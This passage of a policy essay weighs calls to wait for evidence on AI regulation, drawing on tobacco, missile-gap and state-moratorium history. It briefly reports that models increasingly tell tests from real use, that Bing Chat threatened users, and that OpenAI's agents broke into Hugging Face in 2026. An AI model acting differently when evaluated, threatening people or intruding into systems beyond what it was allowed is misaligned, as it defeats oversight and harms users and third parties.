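For MCP, the most useful figure is the share of new MCP servers on the internet that have no authentication, and researchers should count it the same way every year. If it stays near 40 percent among servers built after July 2026, better specifications are not reaching developers, and the makers of the development kits would have to change the defaults. After July 2027, the maintainers may begin to remove features they deprecated in 2026. If they keep postponing the removal of automatic registration because too many companies rely on it, MCP will have become hard to change, as email did.

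The indicator to watch for agent identifiers is how many large shops, banks and payment companies treat an identified agent differently from an anonymous one. If agents come to handle a large share of purchases while almost none of these companies ask them for identification, any company that starts asking will lose business, and changing that will probably require a law.

For content, platforms could publish the share of new uploads that arrive with a valid camera signature and the share that still have it when a viewer opens them. A low share of signed uploads in 2028 would mean little, since most people would still have older phones. If that share were still below half in 2032, four years after California's requirement for devices takes effect, unsigned pictures would remain normal and viewers could infer almost nothing from a missing signature. Researchers could also collect known fakes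 and record how many came from generators that leave no mark. If most did, and most of those generators were models that people can run at home, marking rules would no longer offer much protection against deliberate deception.

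## When "wait for more evidence" is a way of not acting

Better measurements would help with most of the disputes over chips, treaties, open-weight models and provenance. But a call for more evidence can also be a way to avoid making a decision. The Nixon administration's demand for missile inspections in 1970 was probably one example, and the chip industry's complaint in 2026 that location tracking was untested may have been another.

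The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may adopt rules that fail or do harm, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The report recommends no policy, but it gives two reasons to doubt that waiting alone will produce the evidence. Developers have incentives to withhold important information, and pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from actual use.

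### The charge against a high bar of proof

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof makes governments neglect some risks more than others. The paper was partly a response to a 2024 dispute in California over an AI safety bill, SB 1047. Several of the state's members of Congress opposed the bill on the grounds that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

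New dangers are the easiest to neglect, because a good record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record led engineers to discount warnings. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), a post by an advocacy group, adds the example of Mount St. Helens, which geologists expected to erupt although it had been quiet for more than a century. The comparison is imperfect because geologists could study deposits from the volcano's earlier eruptions, and nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes. The lack of a record doesn't show whether a danger is likely.

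Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make hostile statements about a group of people, but the model may still link that group with certain words and ideas in subtler ways. A government that relies on the easiest measurements could conclude that the problem is solved.

Companies also hold much of the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of what went wrong. Casper and colleagues also point to research finding that most academic computer scientists had at some time worked for large technology companies or taken their money.

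To show how familiar the call for evidence is, they ask readers to match three unlabelled quotations to their sources: the California letter, a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, and a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The quotations do sound alike, but this proves little, since a request for evidence can be reasonable in one dispute and an excuse in another, depending on what people already knew.

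### What the tobacco companies did

Two American surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and researchers published the first solid evidence in 1950, according to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*. Cigarette companies responded by funding their own research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how the heads of the largest American cigarette makers set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill persuaded them that supporting research would serve them better than avoiding it, because they could fund sceptics and keep a controversy going. One company, Brown & Williamson, wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 internal memo describing the strategy.

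U.S. Surgeon General Leroy Burney called heavy smoking one of the causes of lung cancer in 1957 and a principal factor in its rise in 1959, according to *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes*. A better-known Surgeon General's report followed in 1964. Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets from 1966 and ended cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, 21 years after the first solid evidence.

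The 1965 law that created the packet warning also contained an early version of what people now call a learning period. It barred federal agencies and states from requiring health warnings in cigarette advertisements until July 1969. Meanwhile, federal officials had to report to Congress every year on the health effects of smoking and on how the companies advertised. As the deadline approached, regulators proposed much stronger limits, and the broadcasting ban soon followed. The delay did harm, but action followed it, probably in part because the delay had a fixed end and officials had a duty to report.

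The companies also used voluntary promises to avoid binding rules. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British tobacco company, showing that the industry knew its voluntary agreements on labels and marketing did not work. Outsiders could prove this only after internal papers came out, and the first research based on such papers appeared in 1995. In 1998, a legal settlement dissolved the 1954 committee's successor and two other industry research bodies. In 2006, a court barred American companies from rebuilding them, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. Fossil fuel companies similarly cast public doubt on severe harms that their own reports had predicted.

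The comparison between tobacco and AI is weaker in one important respect, because tobacco companies demanded proof that already existed, while there is no record of an AI catastrophe. The comparison is closer on who holds the evidence, though AI may be harder for outsiders to study. Any doctor with access to patients could study smoking, but much of the evidence about advanced models is on company servers, and a company can keep outside evaluators from publishing what they find there, as Anthropic did with METR.

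### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues conclude that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass some rules now. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. A lack of evidence can justify delaying a ban, but it strengthens the case for requiring disclosure.

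They propose 15 objectives of the second kind. For example, a government could require developers of the most advanced systems to:

- register each system, even if they don't plan to release it;
- assess its risks and let an independent party do the same;
- document their security measures, their computing power and how they would shut the system down;
- monitor its effects after release and report serious incidents.

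Other objectives include whistleblower protection, labels on AI-generated content and a public institute to study risks. The table counts how many of the 15 were in place in February 2025, by the authors' own assessment. It leaves out measures that were only proposed.

| | Fully in place | Partly in place |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 |
| China | 3 | 6 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 |
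| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 |
| United States | 1 | 0 |

They also credit Brazil with three, but these were in a bill that only the Senate had passed. None of the seven let courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. The rules have changed since then, mainly in the EU, where more of the AI Act now applies, and in some American states. California's SB 53, for instance, makes large developers report serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. The American federal government still has few binding rules of this kind.

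Legal duties matter because without them a company may be safer if it doesn't look for problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help someone sue them. If the law requires every developer to record such risks, staying ignorant is no longer an advantage.

Process rules are also more tolerant of error. If a training-compute threshold only determines who must register, setting it too low does little harm, though setting it too high could still miss a dangerous model.

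Developers may complain about the burden. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest have already promised to do much of this work, but that is less reassuring for a small company that would have to produce ten kinds of document. Critics may also fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that it would do so only if the evidence persuaded people, which is the purpose of collecting it. A more serious limit is that evidence can be ambiguous, as the results of Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological weapons were. A duty to report those results would have informed the government but would not have settled the question.

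### The other side, and why motives are hard to read

One target of the criticism is a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". That position leaves room for lighter measures. Casper and colleagues find the article's four milestones too vague, although one of them, a plan for how governments should respond under different conditions, resembles an if-then commitment. They also complain that the article did not disclose five of its authors' company ties. Bommasani's group has since listed such ties. Disclosure matters, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

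Supporters of evidence-based policy have also become more specific about how to get the evidence. Some want governments to encourage testing before release, track harms after it, and require companies to tell the public more about their safety work. They would protect outside researchers whom a company might ban or sue for trying to break its safeguards. They also want officials to help experts work out where they agree. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise recommends policies that generate evidence. It accepts systematic analysis as evidence, because AI has no equivalent of medicine's randomised trials. These proposals overlap heavily with the 15 objectives, so the disagreement is largely about which measures are "highly committal".

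The California case shows that inferring a motive is risky. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report came out in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 that September. Someone who had read his call for evidence as stalling would have been wrong, or would at least have had to explain why it led to a law within a year. The delay still meant losing SB 1047's requirement for yearly outside audits, which SB 53 does not include.

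Sincere and insincere opponents of a rule are both likely to ask for more evidence. Suppose half of all opponents are sincere, and that 90 percent of the sincere ones and all of the insincere ones make this request. Hearing it then raises the chance that an opponent is insincere from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

It may be more useful to look at how people use evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on federal AI policy, borrows a distinction between issue advocates, who can be sincere but use evidence to narrow the choice to the policy they favour, and honest brokers, who use it to widen the choice.

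### A test for requests to wait

A request to wait can be judged as a plan, whatever the motive behind it. The test below is a synthesis of these arguments, and none of the authors states it in this form. It asks whether the person who wants to wait can say:

1. what evidence would be enough;
2. who will gather it, and whether they will have access to it;
3. by what date;
4. what the person would then support;
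5. whether the option to act will still exist on that date.

Being able to answer all five questions doesn't show that someone is honest, and an honest person, such as Leicht, might be unable to answer the first. But if nobody can answer them, waiting is unlikely to lead to a better decision.

The worked example shows why the second and third questions matter. Installing a safety mechanism at once had an expected cost of 1.4. Suppose the government waits instead, and the chance q that it can still install the mechanism falls by 10 percent a year. If a study shows by the end of the wait whether the danger is real, the expected cost is 4 − 3.4q. Without a study, the government knows no more than it did at the start and can only install the mechanism if that is still possible, so the expected cost is 4 − 2.6q.

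| Length of wait | Cost if a study settles the question | Cost if nobody does a study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| 3 years | 1.52 | 2.10 |
| 10 years | 2.81 | 3.09 |

On these figures, it is worth waiting up to about two and a half years for a good study. If no such study is coming, waiting is never better than acting at once, however slowly the option disappears.

### The attempts to stop states from regulating AI

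In April 2025 the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, asked Congress to override state AI rules or, failing that, to adopt a "learning period moratorium" on new ones. Thierer (2025) counted more than 900 state AI bills in three months and argued that a patchwork of laws would hurt small companies most, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The House then passed a ten-year moratorium as part of a large budget bill. Frazier and Thierer (2025), who supported it, explained it to the public in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill that July by 99 votes to 1.

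In testimony to a House subcommittee, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer named no evidence that Congress should collect during the moratorium and nobody to collect it, though the moratorium's name suggests that someone would be learning. He argued from economic growth, competition with China and the claim that existing consumer and civil rights laws already cover most harms. It is fair to debate these as reasons to prefer federal rules or few rules, but they are not an argument for waiting to learn more, because they would apply whatever the evidence about AI turned out to be.

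The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act does better. Along with its three-year freeze on state laws, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). One safety group still thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (quoted in Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

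| Question | Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence? | None named in the testimony | Audits of four leading developers |
| Who gathers it? | Nobody in particular | Auditors |
| By when? | Ten years | Up to six rounds in three years |
| What happens then? | Congress is free to pass national rules | The freeze and the audits lapse unless Congress renews them |
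| Will the option last? | States can legislate again, but without records of the missing years | The same, but the audits leave some records |

The draft's weakness is the fourth answer. No audit result would commit Congress to anything, and the audits could end just as their results became useful.

Human spaceflight, which Thierer cites as a precedent, shows that a learning period can continue after the learning is done. In 2004 Congress limited the power of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to regulate the safety of passengers on private spacecraft, because officials did not know enough to write good rules. By 2023 the FAA and RAND had reported that they knew enough to start, according to The Space Review. But nobody had agreed in advance what would happen at that point, and Congress kept extending the limit, most recently to 2028. In *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed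 Consent*, the Alliance for Space Development asked for at least eight more years.

Later attempts to override state AI laws have mostly stopped citing a need to learn more. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging such laws. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act could not stand where it conflicted with federal regulation. Colorado replaced its act that May, before any court had ruled on it and before its main duties took effect. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. Whatever the old law's merits, replacing it means nobody will get the evidence that Colorado's experience with it would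 have provided.

The FRONTIER Act, a later bill from the sponsors of the June draft, would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues would class these obligations as process rules, the kind most likely to produce evidence. Little would be lost if federal rules required the same information, but if they required less, Congress would be blocking states from gathering the evidence it said it needed. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, has since proposed keeping stronger state laws in force, which would largely remove this problem.

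### False urgency and the missile gap

People who want action can also misuse a deadline. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence warned that the Soviets might have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, generally gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election, and in March 1961 he asked Congress to speed up the submarine missile programme and double production capacity for Minuteman missiles.

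In September 1961, helped by photographs from new spy satellites, American intelligence put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The true number was probably four. The missile gap was in America's favour. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, said in 1967 that the country would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

The people who raised the alarm may have been sincere. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and President Eisenhower could not fully explain his doubts without revealing secret flights over Soviet territory. As with tobacco, the public could not see the best evidence. But better evidence was coming, because a spy satellite had successfully returned film for the first time in August 1960. A government that asked who was gathering evidence and when it would arrive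 might have expanded its forces more slowly while it waited.

The same five questions, with small changes, work for claims of urgency. Someone who says a window is closing should be able to say what evidence shows this, who measured it, and roughly when it will close. They should also say what finding would persuade them there is more time, and whether a smaller or reversible step would keep the option open in the meantime.

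Supporters of the moratorium on state laws do not answer these questions well. Thierer asked Congress to act "promptly" because of the race with China, but the testimony does not estimate the American lead or how much state laws would reduce it. Both could be studied. Barnett offers better evidence that time to act is running out, but no finding that would justify waiting.

In December 2024, the Center for AI Policy wrote that the warning signs were about as strong as they were likely to get before the first catastrophe. Waiting did bring more evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a much clearer warning than any on the group's list. But the group mainly wanted developers to report their security spending, chips and serious incidents. A government could have adopted those reporting duties in 2024 and repealed them with little harm if the alarm had proved false. It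 would have had 18 months of records when the break-in happened.
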